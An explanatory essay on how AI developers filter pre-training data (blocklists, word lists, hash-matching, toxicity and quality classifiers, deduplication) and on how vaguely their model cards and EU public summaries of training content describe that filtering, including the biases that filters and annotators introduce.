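# What disclosures of training data filtering should specify

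## How training data is filtered and where it is reported

Training data filtering means removing some of the text, images, audio or video that a developer has collected, or giving it less weight, before training an AI model on the rest. Developers do this to keep out illegal files, pornography, abuse, spam, broken pages and repeated content. They usually describe it to the public only briefly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, describes the model's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". This shows that OpenAI removed something, but doesn't specify what OpenAI counted as unsafe, how certain a filter had to be before it removed a page, how much harmless material it removed along with the harmful, or at what stage of training the filtering happened.

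Those gaps matter to downstream users, meaning anyone who relies on a model that someone else made. For example, a company building a sexual-health chatbot on GPT-6 Astra would want to know whether the filter removed frank medical writing. A filtering disclosure is any statement in a model's documentation about what the developer filtered, how and why. Judging how specific it must be to avoid misleading such a company takes some knowledge of how filters work.

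### From web page to training set

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, might copy a clinic's page about treating chlamydia into Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and one of the sources that OpenAI names for GPT-6 Astra. The steps from Common Crawl to training text are easiest to follow in an older, unusually well-documented example. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules used to turn Common Crawl into training text for the Falcon language models.

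Penedo and colleagues first apply a URL blocklist, which checks only a page's address. It removes every page on about 4.6 million listed domains and passes the rest to the next step. They used a list that was originally a blocklist for universities. About 4.5 million of its entries are adult sites and 390 are categorized as hate and racism, so in practice it mainly filters pornography. They tested the list on 832 million pages and inspected by hand the addresses that matched most often. They found fewer than a hundred domains listed by mistake, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, and removed them from the list. These domains had accounted for a significant share of the pages it caught.

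Keyword filters match listed words against a page's address or its text. Penedo and colleagues checked only the address and sorted their terms into three levels of severity. The most plainly pornographic strings exclude a page even when they appear inside a longer word. Others exclude it only when they appear as whole words. Milder terms, such as "sex" and "webcam", exclude it only if the address contains at least two matches, so a sexual health clinic's site has a decent chance of being kept.

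Other teams search the text itself. According to Arnett, Jones and colleagues in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the builders of C4, a widely used web dataset, dropped any document containing any word on a public list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues warn that rules of this kind easily block medical and legal pages. The builders of another corpus, ROOTS, removed a text only if a high proportion of its words were associated with pornographic spam. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web dataset, combines a list of about 13 million domains with one of 36,289 words. Its builders tried to keep words that would delete too much off the list, and used classifiers to catch what the list missed.

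If the clinic's page carries a photograph, hash-matching may come next. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The filter computes the photograph's hash and compares it with the hashes of files already identified as illegal, typically images of child sexual abuse. It removes the photograph if the hashes match and lets it through otherwise. Some versions can still match an image after small changes, such as resizing. Because the filter doesn't assess what a picture shows, it cannot catch an illegal image that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI lists hash-matching, keyword rules and classifiers among the measures it may use against illegal content.

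A classifier gives each text or image a score, and the rule is a cut-off on that score. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples. Google's Jigsaw unit trained its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, on comments from online forums that annotators had marked for profanity, identity-based negativity, insults or threats, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). *WanJuan-CC* used a public set of comments with six labels, including "obscene", "threat" and "identity hate", and counted a comment as toxic if it had any of the six. A hazard classifier works in the same way but targets other content, such as technical writing on biological weapons. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists another common score, perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a given language model.

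Text flagged by a classifier can be tagged or rewritten instead of deleted. Arnett and colleagues report that Google used Perspective scores to tag part of the training data for its PaLM 2 model. Their own pipeline keeps mildly toxic texts with a content warning and rewrites the most toxic ones. Penedo and colleagues deliberately skipped the classifier step and used machine learning only to identify languages, because they wanted what they call neutral filtering.

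Quality filters sort pages on grounds other than harm. The RefinedWeb software scores each page's most likely language and discards the page if the score is below 0.65, which usually means that it contains hardly any natural text. It also discards pages in other languages, such as a Spanish version of the clinic's page, because the dataset is in English. Simple rules on length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words then remove spam. A further pass deletes stray lines such as "like" counters and sign-in buttons, and discards the whole page if those lines hold more than 5% of its words. Many developers instead use a quality classifier, which compares a page with sources they consider good; *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) treats this as a separate filtering strategy. Google's classifier for PaLM scores pages from 0 for high quality to 1 for low.

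Deduplication also uses hashes, but to find near-copies rather than illegal files. Penedo and colleagues compute 9,000 hashes for each document from its overlapping five-token sequences (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.4% chance of counting as duplicates, and two with a similarity of 0.75 have a 76% chance. The team keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster, then finds identical passages of 50 tokens or more and removes every copy.

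Data preparation removed nearly 90% of the documents in the archive, very few of them for safety reasons. The blocklist matched 0.73% of the pages in the trial, whereas the first round of preparation, mostly language identification, removed more than half the archive. A developer can therefore truthfully report very heavy filtering when most of what it removed was spam, duplicates and text in other languages.

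### Thresholds and errors

All of these filters make mistakes, and four terms help describe them. The removal category is the content that the developer wants a filter to remove, as the developer defines it. The threshold is the classifier score above which the filter removes an item. A false removal is an item outside the category that the filter removes, such as the clinic's page when a pornography filter takes it out. A miss is an item inside the category that the filter leaves in, such as a pornographic page on a domain that nobody has listed yet.

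Filtering errors can be counted only once the filtered category is defined. Arnett and colleagues rate texts from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination. A text that objectively mentions violence or a stereotype gets a 0. Implied bias gets a 1, and bias stated clearly but without much aggression gets a 2. Only texts that openly promote hatred, argue for one group's superiority or call for violence get a 3. On this scale a sober newspaper report of a battle is a 0, and deleting it would be a false removal. A developer whose category was simply "violent content" could call the same deletion correct. This problem arises in practice with historical text. The language models the team tried as labellers were very sensitive to any description of violent events, and an existing toxicity classifier reacted too strongly to words like "fear" and "army".

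Once the category is fixed, the threshold determines which kind of error the filter mostly makes. Suppose a developer scores a million pages for toxicity and removes every page above a threshold. Racist rants score near the top and recipes near the bottom. A history of a massacre, which uses ugly words for good reasons, and a sly insult that uses none both score in the middle, with the history slightly higher. A threshold low enough to remove the insult also removes the history, and one high enough to keep the history also keeps the insult. With a given classifier, then, fewer misses generally mean more false removals, and vice versa. Reducing both requires a better classifier, one that scores the insult above the history.

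Filters without a score involve the same trade-off, since a longer word list catches more unwanted text but also deletes more acceptable text. *WanJuan-CC* accepted some misses in its word list to avoid deleting too much. Penedo and colleagues made the opposite choice in deduplication. They skipped an optional check for mistaken matches because they had plenty of web data and cared more about finding every duplicate. Both decisions seem reasonable for their purpose, but "we removed duplicates and unsafe content" would not tell readers which kind of error each filter was set to accept.

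### What filtering is easily confused with

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus, and developers apply the filters described so far before this stage. In post-training, they use more specialised data, including example answers and human preferences, to turn the model into an assistant. Further safeguards can operate when people use the finished model. Model documentation often doesn't separate pre-training, post-training and these safeguards clearly, and a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion about what is in the model.

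Choosing sources is a separate decision from filtering. A developer who builds a corpus only from authoritative collections has selected material rather than filtered it, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* makes the same distinction. Obeying robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may copy, is also selection. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics Whitepaper*, advise researchers to document such choices and the reasons for them. In practice, selection and filtering are easy to confuse. When Penedo and colleagues blocked pornographic sites from RefinedWeb, they used the same step to block Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and the research archive arXiv, because they expected others to combine RefinedWeb with curated collections of that material. The domains excluded at that step are therefore not a measure of harmful content. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model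 Card* covers deduplication, robots.txt, safety filtering and quality filtering in a single sentence.

Developers filter post-training data too, for instance by removing faulty example answers. Removing a bad answer from a set of demonstrations is a much smaller intervention than removing a subject from the pre-training corpus, so it matters which one a disclosure refers to. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* describes the pre-training and post-training data separately, then includes one statement on filtering that mentions neither. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's filtering only as happening "in the course of training".

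A developer can also leave a subject in the training data and afterwards teach the model to refuse certain requests about it. The model has still learned from the material, whereas a pre-training filter removes it before training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) keeps the layers fairly distinct: a general pre-training corpus, demonstrations of correct refusals in post-training, and a fixed safety prompt and input filters when customers use the model through xAI's interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise has one sentence on data filtering and, elsewhere, long passages on refusals and on the classifiers that protect the deployed model. Deployment safeguards such as classifiers and input filters are outside the model, so someone who downloads an openly released model and runs it at home does not get them. This is one reason Arnett and colleagues want safety work on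 open models to start with the training data.

### The documents and their readers

Filtering disclosures appear in four main kinds of document. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, how its makers cleaned it and what it is fit for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short report on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still describes the cards as simple, structured overviews of a model's design and evaluation.

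The system card, a name that Meta and OpenAI brought into use in 2022, covers a model and the safeguards around it. It is often much longer than a model card. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages, one of which covers training data and process. The two terms are not always kept distinct, and Fortune (2025) used both for the same safety report when it covered Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Critics called that a breach of public commitments, which reflects the fact that these documents began as voluntary.

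The public summary is different because the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish one. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The template covers data from all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, and has a field for the measures a provider takes to remove illegal content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 published summaries and 46 other models that appear to need one but for which the lab could find none.

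Downstream users need different things from these documents. A firm that builds a product on a model needs to know whether the data suits its field, and the European Commission expects such firms to use the summary to judge how diverse the data is. A fine-tuner, who trains the model further on new examples, needs to know what is missing in order to add it. If the changes are big enough to make the fine-tuner a provider under the Act, the new summary has to cover only the data used for the modification, so the original developer's disclosure remains the main account of what the base model's training data included and left out. An organisation that deploys a finished product, such as a school or a hospital, may care more about material the filter missed than about material it removed wrongly. Researchers and copyright holders also read the summaries, often without relying on the model. Most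 end users, such as the patients who put questions to the sexual-health chatbot, will never open these documents and depend on the firm that built the chatbot to have understood them.

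## What developers now say about filtering

Most large AI developers now publish at least a sentence about filtering, usually in the public summary that EU law requires. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark. All three date from July. In August, SpacexAI (formerly xAI) published its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers a fine-tuned version called Grok 4.6. In April, DeepSeek (2026) published a model card for DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download. The table gives the main wording from each.

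| Developer and model | Main wording on filtering | What the developer says it filters out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers" | Illegal content; elsewhere, data is filtered for "quality and safety" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | Illegal content |
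| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | The process "may involve filtering irrelevant or harmful content" | Pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material, as examples |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | Measures "designed to avoid or remove content that may be illegal" | Possibly illegal content; elsewhere, data is filtered for "quality and safety" |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "proactive measures aimed at preventing the inclusion of illegal content" | Illegal content |
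| DeepSeek, V4 | "technical methods to acquire and filter these freely accessible data" | Personal and sensitive information |

### Undefined categories

OpenAI uses the phrase "filtered for quality and safety" four times in the GPT-6 Astra summary, for text, audio, video and crawled pages. Its separate statement about illegal content is clearer, because readers can look up the law. But that statement doesn't help the company building the sexual-health chatbot, because a frank page about chlamydia is legal. If OpenAI removed such a page for its subject, it did so under "safety", which it doesn't define.

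Google gives examples, which is better, but it doesn't explain whether "violent" includes a sober newspaper report of a battle. The phrase "irrelevant or harmful" also doesn't separate quality filtering from harm filtering. Google adds that its safety filtering is in line with its "commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" and links to a general page on AI safety, which tells readers about Google's intentions but very little about its filter.

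SpacexAI's phrase "content that may be illegal" covers more than illegal content. A filter for possibly illegal content will also remove some lawful material, such as journalism about drug dealing or extremist groups. How much it removes depends on how cautious SpacexAI is, which the company does not indicate.

DeepSeek has become less specific about its filtering. In a 2025 document explaining how it trains its models, DeepSeek wrote that its filters remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement". It also described using algorithms and manual review to reduce the effect of statistical biases on "the model's values". None of the other five companies mentions its model's values in the summaries above. The V4 model card repeats the earlier passage on personal information but omits the list of harmful categories and the sentence about values. DeepSeek may still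 filter in the same way and have simply shortened the text, but someone who downloads V4 can't tell whether it does.

Anthropic has been more specific in its research than in its public summary. In a post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes using a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information from pre-training data, such as information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of that information is lawful to publish, so a statement about illegal content wouldn't cover it. The post doesn't establish whether the data for Claude Opus 5 went through such a filter, which a company that wants to use the model for vaccine research would have good reason to ask.

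The EU's form has an optional box for other information about data processing, where a developer could define its terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta marked the box as not applicable. Google and SpacexAI left it empty.

These companies do give exact details about some of their filtering. OpenAI says it uses the US Trade Representative's Notorious Markets list as a signal for excluding piracy websites, and SpacexAI names the same list. The summaries are probably less exact about "unsafe" content because of who they are for. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they should help parties with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Copyright holders want to know about piracy sites and crawlers, and have little use for a definition of "unsafe".

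### Hedged verbs and stated aims

OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" four tools, which would be true whether it used all four or only keyword rules. It may mean that the right tool depends on the data, in which case it could say which tool it applies to which data.

SpacexAI commits itself a little further, writing that its measures "include" filtering, keyword rules and classifiers, but it doesn't list hash-matching. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post from 7 August, criticised the company for not mentioning child sexual abuse material in its summary's section on illegal content. The version dated 12 August doesn't mention it either. SpacexAI may check for such material, but its summary gives readers no assurance that it does.

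Google's wording has become less definite. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that its process "involves, on a case-by-case basis," filtering harmful content. By July 2026 this had become "may involve". Google released the model in November 2025, so it presumably knew by then whether it had removed violent content from the training data. The newer document covers several models, and Google may have wanted wording that was true of all of them, but a customer who uses one of those models now has less information than before.

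Developers also hedge when responding to other laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether and why they modified their datasets, and Meta has a Q&A page whose headings closely resemble the law's items. Meta writes there that it applies extensive cleaning and processing, which "may include" removing duplicates and low-quality content and applying "privacy and safety safeguards". Meta doesn't explain what the safeguards are.

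Meta's statement on Muse Spark is vague in a different way, because it describes an aim. Meta says it takes measures "aimed at preventing" the inclusion of illegal content, a claim that would be true however much illegal content got through. OpenAI likewise says its measures are "intended" to avoid or remove such content, and SpacexAI says its measures are "designed" to do so.

Every filter misses something, so a company that claimed to have removed all illegal content would almost certainly be wrong. But a developer can still describe what it did without overclaiming. For example, "We compared every image with a database of known illegal files and removed the matches" is definite without implying that no illegal image remains.

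### Missing amounts and stages

None of the six developers gives the number or share of items that its safety filters removed, or a threshold or error rate for them. They do give the rough size of what was left, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpacexAI each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The phrase "filtered for quality and safety" could describe removing 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, which is 10 billion tokens, or 5%, which is 500 billion. The smaller cut might come from a narrow filter for the worst material, while the larger one would probably reach well into ordinary writing about sex, war or drugs.

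Most of the statements also leave the stage of training unclear. Anthropic writes that it removes illegal content "from the training corpus". According to the same summary, this corpus includes ordinary text as well as prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, a post-training method. Its "scoring" and "moderation" could therefore apply to crawled web pages, users' conversations or both. OpenAI writes that it filtered crawled sources "before training". This can't refer to safeguards on the finished model, but it could refer to filtering for pre-training, post-training or both. DeepSeek is the clearest of the six on this point because it puts its statement under a heading for pre-training, but it doesn't say there which harmful content it filters out, if any.

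### The same text for different models

OpenAI's summaries for three models contain the same sentences on filtering. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) covers a model that came onto the EU market in December 2025, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers one from April 2026. Their statements on illegal content, quality and safety are word for word the same as in the summary for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. OpenAI did update the dates of data collection, the list of models that produced synthetic data and, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the range for the amount of video.

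OpenAI last updated the three documents within five weeks of each other and may have used the same filters for all three models, so the repeated wording doesn't prove that it copied the text without checking it. But the wording is loose enough to stay true even if the filters changed a great deal. A firm moving its chatbot from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra would want to know about such a change but couldn't learn of it by comparing the summaries. OpenAI also states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of training data apply to all later releases in each model's lifecycle, which gives it another reason to keep the language general.

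Google uses a single document for Gemini 3 Pro and seven related models, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AI Accountability Lab objects that Google trained these models in significantly different ways, and points out that Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. Google built the later models on Gemini 3 Pro, so they inherit the effects of any filtering done before its pre-training, but the objection still holds for data that Google added afterwards.

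Some sentences also recur across companies. OpenAI and SpacexAI both describe public datasets as "subject to preprocessing such as quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". Their sentences on reducing personal information and their descriptions of the languages in the data match too. One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have drawn on a common source. Either way, customers can't learn from these identical sentences how the two companies' filters differ.

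### How the reports became more general

Developers made short, general statements about filtering before the EU's form existed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and papers on English language models. They took the models from six leaderboards, chosen to include older and smaller models as well as recent ones. They searched the documents for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate" and sorted what they found into eight filtering strategies.

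Five of these are familiar: authoritative sources, quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, URL blocklists, and word lists and other rules. Some developers instead started from pages that people had recommended, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. Others involved people directly. The builders of ROOTS, the Bloom model's training corpus, held events where language researchers listed sites to crawl. The remaining strategy, "safety policy", means only that the developer relies on its own assessment of what is harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier's example is Google's first Gemini report, which describes safety filtering "to remove harmful content based on our policies".

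They found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. By contrast, OpenAI's report on GPT-3 explained how the company had selected web pages and trained a quality classifier.

Stranisci and Hardmeier describe three stages in how developers have treated harmful content in training data. Developers of early models such as BERT didn't consider it. The next group published specific filtering methods and sometimes the filtered data. More recent reports follow the format of datasheets and model cards but describe filtering only in very generic terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gives little further detail.

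Their history isn't entirely convincing. They credit a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues with prompting the more open period, but their main example of openness, the C4 dataset, is older than that paper. The drift towards generality is also their interpretation of the reports, not something they measured, and it has exceptions, such as Dolma, the corpus for the open OLMo models. Its developers used a classifier trained on a public set of labelled comments, released their filtering code and checked how the classifier treated different dialects of English.

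The EU's requirement seems to have slightly reversed the trend. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written after Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, criticized OpenAI and Google for publishing only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards. Both companies now fill in a form several pages long. Stranisci and Hardmeier had listed OpenAI and Anthropic as disclosing nothing about filtering for GPT-4 and Claude, but both companies now make vague statements about it.

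### How outside assessors score these statements

Two groups grade developers on disclosures of this kind. The AI Accountability Lab concentrates on the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method, which breaks the form into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade. A second person then goes through the scores with the first. The two recorded no disagreements on the first five documents, but their agreement would be stronger evidence of reliability if they had scored separately.

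AIAL currently gives the largest developers mediocre grades. All three OpenAI summaries get a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark get a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, Grok 4.5 a C for both, and DeepSeek V4 a D+ for both. Apertus, an open family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+. Its makers filled in every field and stated where one didn't apply. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the providers of the first summaries, and by the time they wrote, only the Apertus team had replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary.

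The overall grades mostly reflect how developers describe their data sources. The scores for data processing, the part of the form that deals with illegal content, are quite different. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which assessed a June version of OpenAI's summary, gave this part 90% for transparency and 57% for usefulness. The lab marked down the phrase "may include" under completeness, which scored 58%, but gave clarity, consistency and correctness 100% each. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the same scores to Anthropic's quite different sentence about "scoring, moderation, and blocking".

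Neither sentence reveals much, but the score of 90% follows from how the checks are designed. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, and they cover copyright opt-outs as well as illegal content. They test whether a developer has answered the form's questions, none of which covers the definition of "unsafe" or the share of data removed. A developer can therefore complete this part almost perfectly without defining the category of data it removes. Likewise, the 100% that Apertus received here shows that the team answered the questions fully, but doesn't by itself show that a reader could reconstruct the filter.

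The other assessment looks at companies as a whole. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from energy use to protection for whistleblowers. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the team rewrote many indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

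Three of the indicators concern data processing. They cover the methods a developer uses, the purpose of each method and the techniques for carrying it out. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which gives the detailed scoring for one company, shows that a general statement can earn two of the three points. DeepSeek earned the points for methods and purpose with its 2025 list of harmful categories, although it defined none of them. It got no point for techniques, the indicator most likely to lead a developer to explain how its filter decides that a page is violent.

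## Where value choices enter a filter

People have to make a series of decisions before a filter can remove a page for being violent, and some of these are value choices. A value choice is a decision about what to remove that informed people reasonably disagree on and that accuracy alone cannot settle. Better measurement can establish whether two pages are near-copies, but not whether a memoir that describes a rape in detail is "sexual content". Two people can agree on what the memoir says and still disagree about whether a model should learn from it.

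Mistakes and value choices are easy to confuse because both show up as disagreement between the people who label the data. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, sorts its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some were plain errors. In other cases both answers were correct, or the disagreement followed automatically from an earlier one. The remaining disagreements couldn't be explained in any of these ways, and they are the most likely to involve values. More careful labeling would reduce the errors, but annotators could settle the remaining disagreements only if some of them adopted the others' view.

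### Naming the category

The broadest choice is what to call harmful. A filter for obscenity will miss most racism, and vice versa. The experiments in *What Are They Filtering Out?* show how much this matters. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used software to find people's names and matched them to a database of the gender and origin of 10.8 million people, which they had built from Wikidata. Their term "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

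Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database, two-thirds of them Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over the text around these mentions: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
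|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

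The two word lists target different content. C4's list most often matched sexual words, such as "porn" and "nude". HateBase's top matches included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes", along with "married to" and "of white", so it probably also catches a good deal of history and ordinary writing. A developer could use either list and truthfully report that it had removed toxic content.

The classifiers differ almost as much. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, although each flagged more than 2,000. Perspective flagged 459, most of which the other two also flagged. The experiment had no hand-labelled answers to compare the classifiers with, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is error and how much reflects different ideas of harm.

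In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, C4's word list removed nearly twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men, and the list's focus on pornography probably explains much of the gap. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Many developers would want that result, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that it isn't necessarily bad, but a decision about pornography is also a decision about which women appear in the training data. Their conclusion that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most is slightly too strong, because Perspective's figures for women and men are nearly equal and the HateBase list removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The experiment includes only people with Wikidata entries, who are disproportionately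 Western and male, and doesn't cover mentions of groups.

The quality classifiers removed far more text, most of it harmless. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The exact figure is uncertain because it is 93.5% in the paper's text but 90.5% in its table, both in the preprint and in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. With either figure, filtering for "quality" and filtering for "safety" overlap very little, even though developers often mention them together.

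Some categories of filtered text would be hard to guess from the word "safety". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed most text about AI systems, including nearly all negative portrayals of AI, to test whether such writing affects how a model behaves. A developer that did the same for a commercial model could call it safety filtering.

### Labelling guides and annotators

Anyone who trains a classifier must first decide what to tell the annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes between prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one definition, and descriptive guidelines, under which they use their own judgement. Whoever writes prescriptive guidelines makes the value choice by writing the definition. Arnett and colleagues did this when they decided that a text that merely mentions a stereotype should score 0. With descriptive guidelines,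 the annotators and whoever recruits them make the choice.

Someone must then combine several annotators' opinions into one label. According to the survey, 48 datasets resolve disagreements by simple majority, 27 by bringing in extra annotators, eight by holding meetings and nine by discarding the disputed items. Suppose five annotators read a joke about Muslims, and the two who find it hateful are the only Muslims among them. A majority vote would label the joke harmless. Discarding the joke avoids that result, but removing contested cases from the training data leaves the classifier untrained on them, and it will still have to score such cases in web text. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) criticises majority voting for suppressing minority opinions and proposes predicting how different groups of annotators would see text about different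 groups of people.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how much annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and then answer questions about their attitudes. Some posts were anti-Black, some were in African American English and some merely contained swearing. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist (0.53). Conservatives tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist and the swearing as slightly more offensive.

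In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and conservatives found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Contrary to the team's expectation, neither study found that white annotators rated such posts as more toxic than Black annotators did.

Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of annotators who held stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other annotators (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team calls this analysis a pilot. The result is suggestive evidence that a developer who uses Perspective also adopts some people's view of what is racist.

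Outsiders can overlook harm, but they can also rate content as more toxic than members of the targeted group do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found this pattern for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A filter based on outsiders' labels would therefore tend to remove some writing that the groups themselves consider harmless.

A more balanced panel would not settle every dispute. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement between raters of 0.27 on a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 on a safety dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Demographics, especially age, helped to predict the toxicity ratings. They did little to predict the safety ratings, even with 123 ratings for each item, so people of the same age, sex and race evidently disagree about safety as well.

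Knowing who the annotators were would help a reader judge a classifier, but more than half of the datasets in the *Web(er) of Hate* survey lack this information. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its 16 annotators were all university-affiliated men from one country with training in machine learning, and that most were not native English speakers. A developer can then see that no women helped decide what counted as toxic.

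### Borrowed lists and the C4 audit

Many developers use a list that someone else made for another purpose instead of writing their own definition. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the builders of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, filtered adult content with a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries that schools usually use to control internet access. A page unsuitable for a classroom may still be useful training data, but the list's maintainers have no particular reason to consider that.

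C4's word list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Removing "sex" from the suggestions barely affects users, because they can still type it, but C4's filter used the same list and deleted every page containing the word.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 pages that the list had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. Of the 22 kinds of identity term the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be on a page the list removed. The team read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of the deleted pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

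The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the exact rates are uncertain because the software's developers trained it on tweets, which differ from most web pages.

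Many of these deletions were false removals by any sensible definition, since hardly anyone who wants to remove obscenity also wants to remove a parliamentary debate on same-sex marriage. The value choice was to use such a crude proxy and accept losing pages like these in order to remove pornography and slurs.

Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering web data with word lists. Some developers have since become more careful. Penedo and colleagues searched only page addresses, and Dolma's developers checked how their classifier treated different dialects. But the method is still in use. In *Position*, a paper on how censors could use AI safety techniques, Ball and Hackemann (2026) give "dirty word" counting as an example of how developers find adult sites that blocklists miss. Ungless and colleagues, who call the idea of "dirty" data highly subjective, advise developers to test their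 filters for bias.

### Thresholds, units and exceptions

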